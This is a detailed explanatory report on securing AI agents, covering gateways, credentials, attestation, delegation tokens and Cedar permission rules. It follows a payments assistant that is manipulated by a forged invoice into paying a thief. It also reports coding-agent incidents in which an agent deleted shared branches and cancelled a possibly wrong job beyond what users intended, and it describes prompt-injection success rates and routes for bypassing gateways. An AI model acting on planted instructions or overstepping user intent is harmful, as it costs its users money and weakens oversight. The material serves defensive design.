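The premises about routes and credentials partly back each other up. To pay someone without the gateway, the agent needs both a route to the bank and a credential that the bank accepts. The agent can't use a leftover credential if the network blocks every route except the gateway, and the bank will refuse a direct payment if only the gateway has a credential. A customer who is unsure of one premise can concentrate on the other, although securing both is safer.

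This doesn't work for destinations that accept anything from anyone. The rule against emailing personal data is harder to enforce than the payment cap because text can leave a company by many routes, some of which need no credential.

The premise about credentials may stop being true within a week of deployment. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives an example for the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of libraries that check agents' actions against written rules. An agent receives an email credential for one task, then moves on to another that doesn't involve email. The toolkit doesn't track or revoke the credential, so anyone who takes over the agent during the second task also gains access to email. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from a separate service.

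The policy premise can fail if a developer forgets to load any rules. Microsoft's toolkit then allows every action by default, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production that reverses this default. When a customer attaches a policy to the AWS gateway, the gateway blocks everything the policy doesn't expressly permit. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to start from refusal because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed.

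Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists a gap between the documented controls and how an organisation has deployed them as one of the remaining risks. Such a gap can cause three of the four premises to fail.

### Inside the agent's process or outside it

The toolkit is also the subject of a dispute about where a checkpoint belongs. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) advertised "OS-level security" for agents. A week later, mosiddi's *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, called it "the kernel" for AI agents, among other things. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and ordinary programs can reach files, devices and the network only through it.

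Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentKernel* that the toolkit doesn't work this way. The toolkit's core policy engine is a library inside the agent's own process, so a compromised agent could change or ignore the rules. By Anderson's standard, the engine would then be neither tamper-proof nor always invoked.

On its limitations page, Microsoft also classes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware", as opposed to isolation by the operating system or hardware, and recommends containers and network policies beneath it to catch escape attempts. In May 2026, Microsoft presented the toolkit's ability to add checks "in the same process" as the agent as a convenience (Microsoft, 2026). Customers who have read only the launch announcement will expect much more than Microsoft promises on the limitations page.

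According to mosiddi, the toolkit's policy engine can also run as a sidecar, a separate container next to the agent's. The criticism applies less well to this setup, because the agent can't tamper with the engine's memory. But if the agent's container can open its own connections to the outside, the agent's code can still bypass the sidecar, so the customer also needs network rules that close those routes.

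Other products also leave the checks to the developer. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025), which proposes a rival design, notes that developers using OpenAI's AgentKit have to place the checks in the agent's workflow themselves, while those using Microsoft's Agent Framework or Google's equivalent write them in code.

Zou and colleagues propose a separate kernel for agents, in which an agent can reach models, tools and storage only through three adapters. They call this design non-bypassable, but they also write that the whole security argument depends on the adapters being the only paths, and that enforcing this is "a deployment responsibility". An agent with leftover credentials or direct access to files would bypass their checks much as it would bypass Microsoft's. Their design can also run as a library embedded in the agent framework, which is close to the arrangement they criticise.

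AgentKernel also has trouble meeting Anderson's requirement that the checkpoint be small. Its trusted computing base contains a central registry of agent identities, the local kernel, the adapters, a component inside Linux, the cryptography, and two language-model classifiers. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this base is large, that they haven't minimised it, and that nobody has yet established how well the classifiers withstand attack. Their criticism of Microsoft's toolkit is still sound, and a separate kernel is harder to tamper with than a library. But a customer who uses one still depends on the premises about routes and credentials.

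### What a checkpoint can judge from where it sits

AgentKernel's more original contribution is a way to combine checks at the gateway with checks in the operating system. A gateway can inspect a tool call but not what the tool does afterwards, and a tool that receives a harmless-looking request can still open files or start programs that the request never mentioned. The operating system can detect those actions but not the reasons for them, so it can't distinguish a file that the agent saves at the clerk's request from one that it saves because of planted text.

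AgentKernel first evaluates the tool call based on the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and the tool's declared needs. It turns the verdict into a list of permitted system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a connection, and loads the list into Linux before the tool starts. Linux then blocks all other system calls from the tool and any program it starts. Zou and colleagues argue from the design that this property holds, but have not proved it mechanically. It also applies only to tools that run on machines the customer controls, which excludes the bank's computers.

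*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that sits inside an operating-system kernel, but it recommends that customers who face sophisticated attackers run the governance software inside a hypervisor. A hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and keeps them apart with help from the processor. The boundary between them is substantially harder to break than the gateway's own, but a hypervisor can't check whether a payment is going to the packaging supplier or to a thief.

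| Placement | How an action can miss it | What it can judge | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | The code doesn't call it, or other code in the process alters it | Tool calls and the agent's intermediate results | What happens outside the process |
| Separate gateway | The agent has another route, and a credential if the target asks for one | Names, arguments and results of tool calls | What a tool does after it accepts a call |
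| Operating system or network | The action takes place on a machine or network that it doesn't control | Files, programs and connections | The purpose of an action, and usually its business content |
| Target system, here the bank | None, for actions on that system | The final instruction, whoever sends it | The emails and requests that led to it |

The target system is best placed for complete mediation. No payment leaves the company's account unless the bank makes it, so a cap the bank enforces holds for the assistant, for a second agent that nobody registered, and for a clerk. The guarantee no longer depends on the premises about routes and credentials to the bank. Saltzer and Schroeder's basic picture of protection is similar, with a wall around each object and a guard at the door.

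AWS reasonably argues against relying on this alone. It says hard-coded checks in agent and tool code are more robust than instructions to the model, but become difficult to audit and manage when spread over many tools and services. A company with 200 internal systems can't easily maintain the same rule in all of them, and many of them don't support it anyway. For example, a bank may offer a daily limit but is unlikely to check whether an invoice matches an order. For a few irreversible actions, it is probably worth enforcing the most important limit at the target, even if the gateway duplicates it, and leaving the rules that need more context to the gateway.

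*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design meant to combine the advantages of several placements. A "reasoning plane" makes each decision with full information about the agent, the people it acts for and the session so far. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) then carry out the decision with controls the company already owns. An action goes ahead only if every plane involved confirms its part. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system writes its audit record. It can allow, block, pause, modify, defer or roll back an action, escalate it to a human, or narrow the agent's permissions.

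Checking the plan early could stop a harmful series of individually permitted steps before the first one. But a plan exists only inside the model and the runtime, so this check works only if the runtime hands the plan over and then follows it. The network and identity controls don't need that cooperation, and they have to catch whatever the plan left out. Tallam says that the architecture directs these controls and doesn't replace them. He argues for the architecture's correctness properties but doesn't formally prove them. His measurements cover the core of the policy engine, where a decision took a few millionths of a second. He has yet to test the full system with live agents. The design is plausible, but there is little evidence so far on how completely it would mediate a real agent's actions.

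### Agents that the platform doesn't see

A badly placed gateway misses some of an agent's actions, whereas a registry can miss the agent altogether. Microsoft Defender, the company's security-monitoring product, watches AI agents through its connection with Agent 365. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, lists the five kinds of agent that it covered in November:

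- agents that users build in Copilot Studio, which needs little programming
- agents that developers build in Foundry
- agents from the Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot
- agents from outside Microsoft, if their developers used the Agent 365 software kit
- local agents on employees' devices.

The protection for local agents is in preview and supports four products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot are not included because Microsoft operates them itself, and their activity goes into a separate audit system. The Agent 365 inventory can copy entries from other companies' platforms, so an agent may appear there without being one of the five kinds that Defender monitors.

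A platform can monitor agents without blocking their harmful actions. Scalzi found that the default rules for real-time protection run in audit mode, which records suspicious actions but lets them continue. Scalzi recommends a new blocking rule that covers all agents. For Copilot Studio agents, a further setting makes Defender inspect each tool call before the agent runs it. Until someone changes these settings, an agent that is registered and visible can still do harm.

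Suppose someone in the finance department builds a second payments assistant with an open-source framework and runs it on a spare server. This assistant is none of the five kinds. It has no agent identity in Entra, the policy doesn't apply to its tool calls, and Defender's agent monitoring raises no alert about it. It can still pay suppliers if it has a key that the bank accepts. Aviatrix, which sells network controls and so has an interest in saying this, correctly warns that agents with no connection to a governance framework have no policy applied to them.

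Even strict platforms do not check every action. Zou and colleagues describe OpenFang, an open-source runtime with mandatory checks on every agent it hosts. Agents that run elsewhere can connect to it and exchange messages, but it does not check their model calls, memory or tools.

A registry works as a checkpoint only if other systems refuse unregistered agents. Otherwise, registration is voluntary. If the company's payment system accepts only credentials that the identity provider issues to registered agents, the second assistant's first payment will fail, which gives its developer a good reason to register it. Microsoft's figure of 50 million registered agents doesn't show what share of all agents is registered, and that share can't be calculated from a registry's own entries. A company can look for missing agents by comparing the bank's record with the gateway's log, because an automated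 payment that appears only in the bank's record bypassed the gateway.

### What comes in through the gateway

If the customer has closed every other route, all tool calls pass through the gateway. But the gateway also carries text from the tools back to the model, and some of that text may be hostile. GatewayBench, the comparison of seven gateways by Zheng and colleagues, shows how much this risk depends on the gateway's design.

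The main experiment used 450 tasks in customer management, finance and travel. A third were ordinary tasks, a third put a malicious instruction in the user's own request, and a third used an indirect attack, planted either in a tool (102 tasks) or in data returned by the agent's environment (48 tasks). Fixed rules checked the final state of the simulated systems to see whether the agent had completed the task or carried out the attacker's goal. The average results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with no irrelevant tools added.

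| Result | Four gateways that list all tools | Three gateways that make the model search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Attacks in the user's request that succeeded | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Attacks through tools or data that succeeded | 47.2% | 30.9% |

The search-based gateways cut indirect attacks by about a third with almost no loss of performance on ordinary work. The reduction came from attacks through malicious tools. For attacks in returned data, the two designs stayed within about three percentage points of each other, however many irrelevant tools Zheng and colleagues added. They explain that a gateway determines which tool descriptions the model reads, but not what the environment sends back.

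Search alone doesn't seem to explain how well a gateway protects the agent. Among the three search-based gateways, attacks through tools succeeded about 20% of the time with Bifrost, 33% with Strata and 41% with Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions, which kept some malicious text from reaching the model. The difference among these gateways is as large as the difference between the two designs, and a buyer who asks only whether a gateway uses search would miss it.

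A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is failing at tasks in general. With GPT-5.1, only 11.3% of indirect attacks succeeded through Enkrypt, the lowest rate of any gateway with that model and runtime. But the agent completed only 23.3% of its ordinary tasks because it couldn't follow Enkrypt's steps for finding tools, and it failed at the attacker's tasks for the same reason. With GPT-5.4, it completed 86.7% of ordinary tasks, and 38.0% of indirect attacks succeeded.

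In the same experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that weaker models often skipped the search and called tools by invented names. This casts doubt on AWS's claim that an agent can't attempt to use a tool it doesn't know exists. The AWS gateway can hide tools that the policy would always forbid, which probably does reduce such attempts, but each call still has to be checked in case an agent guesses a real tool's name.

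Zheng and colleagues ran each task only once per configuration because of the cost, and newer models have replaced the two they tested. The direction of the main result is still fairly convincing, since each of the three search-based gateways let through fewer indirect attacks with GPT-5.4 than any of the other four. The size of the effect is less certain and depends on the rest of the system. When they kept GPT-5.1 but changed the runtime, ordinary performance improved with all seven gateways, and fewer indirect attacks got through with six. They also left the gateways in their default configurations, so the results don't show how many attacks a carefully written policy would have blocked.

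The packaging supplier's forged invoice reaches the assistant as returned data. The choice between the two designs made little difference against this kind of attack, so the supplier-file rule remains the better protection.

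## Proving which agent is acting and for whom

A company may want a 10,000-euro cap for its payments assistant, a lower one for an agent that orders stationery, and none for the clerk. A gateway can apply these rules only if it knows who is asking. Vendors often meet this need with a "verified agent" badge, which may answer any of four questions:

- Which account made the request?
- Which software is running behind that account?
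- On whose authority is it acting?
- Does the agent behave well?

A platform can provide evidence of an agent's account, software and authority that someone else can check. This evidence doesn't show whether the agent behaves well. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, writes that the identity layer being built for agents on the web "will tell you who's knocking" but not whether to let the agent in.

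### How an agent gets a credential

The quickest way to give an agent access is to copy an API key, which works like a password for software, into its settings. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that the key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has it can make the same calls. Keys also tend to sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and they may still work months after the task that needed them has ended.

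A short-lived credential avoids most of this. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe how their company, Aurite AI, issues one. For the payments assistant, the process would work roughly as follows.

1. The runtime starts on a company server and asks an identity service for a credential.
2. The service observes facts that the running program can't choose for itself, such as what it is, where it runs and under which service account.
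3. If these match the entry for the payments assistant, the service signs a credential that contains the assistant's name and expires within minutes.
4. The runtime presents the credential when it connects to the gateway, and proves that it holds the private key that belongs to it. The gateway checks the service's signature, the expiry time and the proof.
5. Before the credential expires, the runtime asks for another and the service repeats its checks. To cut the assistant off, the company tells the service to stop issuing.

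Nobody has to set up a password by hand, which matters for agents that exist for only one task. NIST recommends existing standards for this, including SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs.

The gateway has to use the identity authenticated through the connection. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if the gateway accepts a name that the agent's software writes into a message header, the agent can choose its own identity.

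In Silverlock's design, the runtime holds the private key and never gives it to the model, so a forged email can't trick the model into revealing it. The email could still trick the model into making a permitted tool call, though, and the runtime would use the key for that call.

The proof of possession may also cover less than a buyer expects. One common method, DPoP, makes the client sign each request, so a thief who copies the credential without the key can't use it. But Silverlock notes that the signature covers only the request type and web address, not the message body, so it normally leaves out a payment's amount and account number. Silverlock proposes that the runtime finalise the complete request before anyone authorises it, then send exactly that request.

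### What a shared login hides

Some companies let an agent sign in as a person. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, told NIST that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every audit log. Its members report that private equity firms have given AI assistants their partners' credentials so the assistants can read email and documents for possible acquisitions, and that insurance companies have agents that decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. These reports include no numbers, so they don't show how common the practice is.

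If the payments assistant used the clerk's login, the bank's record of the 8,400-euro payment would name the clerk. The clerk could deny having made it, either truthfully or to shift the blame to the assistant. The company also couldn't block the assistant's access without blocking the clerk's, or set different limits for them at the bank.

People can share a login with an agent without quite meaning to. A coding agent on a developer's laptop often runs under the developer's own account, so it has the developer's access and its commands appear under the developer's name. NIST also warns about an MCP feature that lets the software ask the user for more information mid-task. MCP's rules include a warning against using the feature for sensitive information, but a user who types in a password anyway lets the agent impersonate them.

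Consumer services have a harder problem, because a shop doesn't control its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from its owner. Standards bodies are working on credentials that tie an agent to a person, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is easier.

### A token that names both the user and the agent

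The alternative to impersonation is delegation, in which the agent acts under its own name with some of the clerk's authority. The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard supports this. When the clerk signs in, the runtime receives a token for the clerk and sends it to the company's authorisation server with the assistant's own credential. The server checks both, confirms that this assistant may act for this clerk, and signs a new token for the payment system. The new token's main fields might be these:

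| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The person whose authority the agent uses | The clerk |
| act | Who is acting | The payments assistant |
| aud | The system that should accept the token | The payment system |
| scope | What the token permits | Submitting supplier payments |
| exp | When it expires | In ten minutes |

The payment system can now record that the assistant paid on the clerk's behalf. If the assistant passes part of the job to another agent, a new token can name that agent as the current actor and, within the same field, list the assistant as the previous one. Silverlock says existing standards handle one handoff better than a long chain of them or a task that several people share. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the original authority along a chain and narrow it at each step.

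South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a more explicit version. They extend the web's existing sign-in standards with three tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records the limited authority the user grants the agent. They also propose translating permissions the user states in ordinary language into access rules that people can inspect. Because the user's grant is separate from the agent's identity, the clerk can withdraw the grant while the assistant goes on working for other clerks.

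Either kind of token shows that the assistant had the clerk's authority to pay suppliers, but not that the clerk wanted a particular payment. If the assistant runs every night on a schedule, there may be no clerk in the usual sense, and the authority comes from whoever approved the schedule, perhaps a year earlier. The rules on permissions cover how narrow that authority should be.

### Checking which software is running

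The identity service in the steps above relies on the server to report correctly which program is running. An intruder who controls the server's operating system could falsify that report. Remote attestation reduces this risk by having the processor produce the evidence of which program is running.

It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of the computer that the processor isolates even from the operating system.

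1. As software loads into the protected area, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the software at all. This is the measurement.
2. A verifier, for instance the payment system, sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
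4. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the measurement with an expected value that it already has for the approved version of the software.
5. If they match, the verifier accepts requests from that environment, or the identity service gives it a credential.

The result is good evidence that a particular version of the software started on genuine hardware. Sharma's *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes linking the measurement to the token for each kind of action, so that a compromised program elsewhere on the machine can't reuse the token. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) similarly recommends a short-lived identity tied to signatures of the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation.

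Sharma estimates that a full attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds, and so proposes repeating it only at intervals, such as every 60 seconds in a hospital example. That would probably be frequent enough for supplier payments. Sharma has checked a small formal model of the design but has not yet measured the design's speed on real hardware.

A match doesn't show that the software is good, because faulty software also has a fingerprint. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an attacker replacing an agent's supporting library with a compromised version. Attestation would catch the replacement if the measurement covers the library and the expected value predates the attack. If the company had already built and approved a version with the compromised library, the values would match. The source of the expected value therefore matters. If the vendor supplies both the software and the expected value,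 the comparison protects the customer from an intruder at the vendor's data centre, but not from the vendor.

### When the model runs on another company's servers

Many companies rent access to a model and run only the runtime themselves. An attestation of that runtime covers the program that calls the model, so it can show which web address the program will call. The encrypted connection shows that the reply came from whoever controls that address. Neither shows which model produced the reply. The model provider could switch to a newer version, or to a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and the runtime's measurement would stay the same.

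This makes the Coalition for Secure AI's recommendation hard to follow for a rented model. The customer can sign its own code, but only the provider can supply evidence about the model. To be useful, that evidence would have to come from the machines that handled the customer's request and cover both the model's parameters and the software that runs them. The customer would also need an expected value to compare it against. Since most commercial providers keep their parameters secret, this value has to come from the provider or from an auditor to whom the provider has given access.

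With all of that, the customer could verify that the model answering today is the one it tested last month. This would be useful, because test results otherwise lose their value whenever the provider changes something. The customer still wouldn't know how the model will respond to an email that wasn't in the tests.

Sharma's design avoids part of the problem by leaving the model outside the protected area, on a processor treated as untrusted. The protected area contains a component that prevents the model from producing any action the written policy forbids. Attestation then covers that component, which is enough for rules that don't depend on the model's good behaviour. However, Sharma acknowledges that the system will carry out a harmful action that complies with the policy, and sign it into the audit trail "with a clean compliance record".

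### IDs that outsiders can use

The checks described so far serve the company that deploys the agent. The packaging supplier has no account in the company's directory and can't read its logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID and making information about the instance available to the people who deal with it. The paper considers IDs most useful where a system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting real people. A supplier who received a strange email from the assistant could use the ID to find out which company deploys it and complain to that company.

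*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes IDs as part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agents. Some of these systems would attribute actions to agents and their users, while separate ones would shape how agents interact or detect and remedy harm.

An ID that helps a supplier trace an agent may also help shops track the person it acts for. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the IETF, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what this means for the people they act for. If an agent used one permanent ID everywhere, shops could combine its purchases into a profile of its owner. A new ID for each purchase would prevent that, but a shop with a complaint would then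 depend on the ID's issuer to reveal who was behind the purchase.

### Where NIST's work stands

NIST has spent 2026 gathering views on agent identity and hasn't yet issued a standard for it. In February its cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper for a possible project that would apply existing identity standards to agents. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project would demonstrate this in enterprise settings with existing commercial products and lead to a practical guide.

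The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. In November the listing still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more, and a draft project description is still to come. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) A second blog post, on design tenets for agent identity systems (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

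In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. An agent's tokens need the same protection, so a buyer can already ask a vendor about these practices.

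Companies seem to agree on the general direction. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviewed responses to a separate NIST request about agent security. It found that Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others supported unique credentials, limited authority and revocation at machine speed. Respondents also agreed that NIST's current digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so they have a commercial interest in these measures.

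### Payment schemes

The card networks have moved faster than NIST, but for a narrower purpose. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors. The agent signs its web requests, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists. Forkast's *What is agent identity* covers both the protocol and a more ambitious academic design, in which agents could use a naming service to find each other by capability. That design is not yet an industry standard.

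A merchant can use Visa's signature to confirm that it is dealing with a recognised agent, and then allow the agent onto its site instead of blocking it as a bot. The signature doesn't show the buyer whether the agent chose the right shop or whether the shop is honest.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent addresses authority more directly. Gorlla (2026), in *Identity is not enough*, describes it as tamper-resistant audit trails for agent transactions. Such a trail is more useful when the buyer has stated the intent precisely. If someone authorises "these shoes, in size 42, for up to 90 euros", a purchase for 140 euros plainly exceeds the authority. But even a perfect record of the instruction "pay the invoice that came this morning" may not settle which invoice the buyer meant.

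### A fraudulent invoice and an agent with perfect credentials

Suppose the company has done everything right, so the assistant has its own short-lived credential, the clerk has delegated authority to it, and attestation covers both the runtime and the model. The assistant then receives the forged invoice in the packaging supplier's name, follows the instructions in the email, and pays 8,400 euros into the thief's account.

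| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which account made the request? | A valid credential and proof of the private key | The payments assistant |
| Which software is running? | A signed measurement that matches the expected value | The approved runtime and model, unmodified |
| On whose authority? | A valid delegation token | The clerk's, for supplier payments |
| Did the agent behave well? | None of the above | It paid a thief |

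Every identity check passes and gives a correct result. The results would be the same for the genuine invoice, since the two cases differ only in the text of an email, which none of the checks examines. Better cryptography can't change this, because stronger signatures would only make the company more certain that its own assistant made the payment.

The delegation was too broad, and the clerk's token should have included the supplier-file rule. But in that case the rule, rather than the proof of identity, would have stopped the payment. A token is a reasonable place to put such a rule, but a buyer who sees only that the agent is "verified" can't know whether the token contains one.

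Identifying the agent does not identify the people who write to it, so verifying the supplier's identity could have helped the company more. If the real supplier had signed its invoices with a key the company already knew, the forgery would have lacked a valid signature.

Gorlla, whose company CTGT promotes checks on agents' outputs, cites a similar real case. An AI system at an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market produced a false positive with more than a million dollars of exposure. The identity and authorisation were both valid, and a check on the output caught the error. This is a vendor's brief account of its own success, so it is weak evidence that such checks usually work, but it illustrates that a system with valid credentials can still make a costly mistake.

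The best argument for identity is that it makes the aftermath much easier to manage. Because the assistant has its own credential, the company can stop it without locking out the clerk. If the company only stops renewing a ten-minute credential, the assistant may keep making payments for up to ten minutes. Oswal and Cadeddu's system also checks a kill switch before authorising each action, so a revocation takes effect at the next action.

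The company can also list every payment the assistant has made since the email arrived to find out whether the thief sent more than one invoice. Microsoft's Entra, for example, lists owners and keeps sign-in logs for each managed agent, as Scalzi notes, so an investigator knows whom to call. Even the clean attestation helps, because it makes software tampering an unlikely explanation and lets investigators turn to what the assistant read that morning.

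These benefits can also prevent later losses. If the company stops the assistant after one bad payment, the assistant won't make a second, and an employee who knows the log will show who did what may be less tempted to misuse the assistant. But someone first has to notice that the payment was wrong, and the credentials don't show that. In this case, the first warning might come a month later, when the real supplier calls about an unpaid invoice.

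## What permissions can prevent

The assistant could pay the forged invoice because its permission to pay suppliers covered every account. A permission is a rule that lets a particular user or program take a particular action, sometimes only under certain conditions. "The payments assistant may pay suppliers" is a permission, and so is "the payments assistant may pay up to 10,000 euros to any of these forty accounts". The narrower permission would have blocked any payment to the thief, whatever the email led the model to do.

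The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder also set out, is to give each user and program only the permissions its job requires. A default-deny system refuses every action that no rule expressly allows. A company needs both, because a default-deny system will still allow everything once somebody adds a broad enough rule.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A conventional payment program takes the same steps every time, so its developers can list the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it works, and the clerk may ask it for something new tomorrow. Companies are therefore tempted to grant more permissions than today's task requires, and an attacker can then exploit the extra ones by sending the agent a forged email.

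### How AgentCore Policy evaluates a tool call

Amazon's AgentCore gateway checks tool calls with a component called Policy, which became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for specifying who may do what. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* and *Schema constraints* describe the process.

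1. AgentCore reads the list of tools behind the gateway and generates a schema, in which each tool is a possible action and each argument has a type, such as text or whole number. A rule has to fit this schema, so it can't refer to a tool that doesn't exist.
2. When a tool call arrives, the gateway turns it into a request with four parts: the principal (who is calling), the action (which tool), the resource (which gateway) and the context (the arguments).
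3. The policy engine compares the request with every rule. Each rule is either a "permit" or a "forbid".
4. If any forbid rule matches, the engine refuses the call. If none does and at least one permit rule matches, it allows the call. If no rule matches, it refuses.

A rule for the payments assistant might look like this, with the names shortened and the amount in whole euros:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
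  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___pay_supplier",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payments-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "payments-assistant" &&
  context.input.amount <= 10000 &&
  ["PACKAGING-ACCOUNT", "PRINTER-ACCOUNT"]
    .contains(context.input.account)
};
```

If the assistant asks to pay 8,400 euros to the packaging supplier's usual account, every condition holds and the gateway allows the call. If it asks to pay 8,400 euros to the account in the forged invoice, the last condition fails. No permit rule matches, so the gateway refuses. (Policy also has a log-only mode, which AWS provides for recording decisions without blocking anything. A buyer should check that someone has switched it to enforcement.)

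The username in this rule comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter, as AWS points out. The amount and the account come from the model's own tool call, but the rule is still safe because it compares them with fixed values. A condition such as "the invoice_approved field is true" would offer almost no protection if the model filled in that field.

Cedar rules also can't look anything up in the company's supplier file. The accounts have to be in the rule itself, so someone has to edit the rule whenever a supplier changes banks.

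### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so under the rule above, the assistant could pay the packaging supplier 8,400 euros five times in a day. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS released in the summer of 2026 an extension of Cedar called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. AgentCore supports Dogwood, and existing Cedar rules remain valid.

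An example policy in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* suits the payments assistant because it allows a transfer only to an account that a lookup tool returned earlier in the same session. If the lookup tool reads the supplier file, the policy blocks transfers to the forged account without anyone having to copy forty account numbers into a rule. The assistant could still look up and pay the wrong supplier, but the money would at least go to an existing supplier.

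Dogwood rules can also keep running totals, which a daily cap requires. However, in AgentCore these totals cover a single session, and AWS warns that they are not a hard limit on a caller who controls the session's identifier. Even without an attacker, two invoices for 8,400 euros will both pass a 10,000-euro cap if each of the clerk's requests starts a new session. The company would need to enforce the cap at a point all payments pass through, such as the bank.

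Small differences in a rule's wording can also change what it prevents. In an example that InfoQ recounts, a cap of 5,000 dollars holds if the rule adds up requested transfers, but lets 6,000 through if it adds up completed transfers, because it then ignores those still in progress. AWS's tools for analysing Cedar rules might help people find such mistakes, but they don't work on conditions about earlier calls. Ray's work on restricted policy languages suggests that analysis is possible for simple caps, so better tools may come.

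### Permitted, intended and harmless

Even a well-written rule determines only whether an action is permitted. It doesn't determine whether the user intended the action or whether the action is harmless, and every combination of the three can occur.

| Permitted | Intended | Harmless | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A thief persuades the clerk to change the account in the supplier file, and the clerk asks the assistant to pay it |
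| Yes | No | Yes | The assistant pays a genuine invoice a day before the clerk wanted |
| Yes | No | No | The assistant pays an old invoice that the company is disputing |
| No | Yes | Yes | The clerk asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice for 12,000 euros |
| No | Yes | No | The clerk, fooled by the forged email, tells the assistant to pay the new account, which isn't in the file |
| No | No | Yes | The assistant tries to check an exchange rate that nobody asked about |

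Permissions prevent harm in the fifth case and get in the way in the fourth. They do nothing about the first three.

Agents sometimes take actions that their permissions allow but their users didn't intend, even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A narrower permission, such as one to delete only local branches, would have prevented the first mistake, but it would also have blocked a user who did want to clean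 up the server.

### The confused deputy

Forged invoices exploit a weakness that programmers knew about long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it recorded usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

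The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to keep the two separate. A list of forbidden file names wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there could be legitimate. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose which authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

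Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it and so can't give one to the compiler.

The payments assistant is a deputy in the same position. The thief can't pay money out of the company's account, but the assistant can, and the thief's email supplies the account number. The compiler at least received the file name in a fixed place, while the model gets the clerk's request and the email as one stream of text. With capabilities, after the clerk's request, a program would read the supplier file and issue a token for the packaging supplier's account. The forged email could contain an account number but not a valid token.

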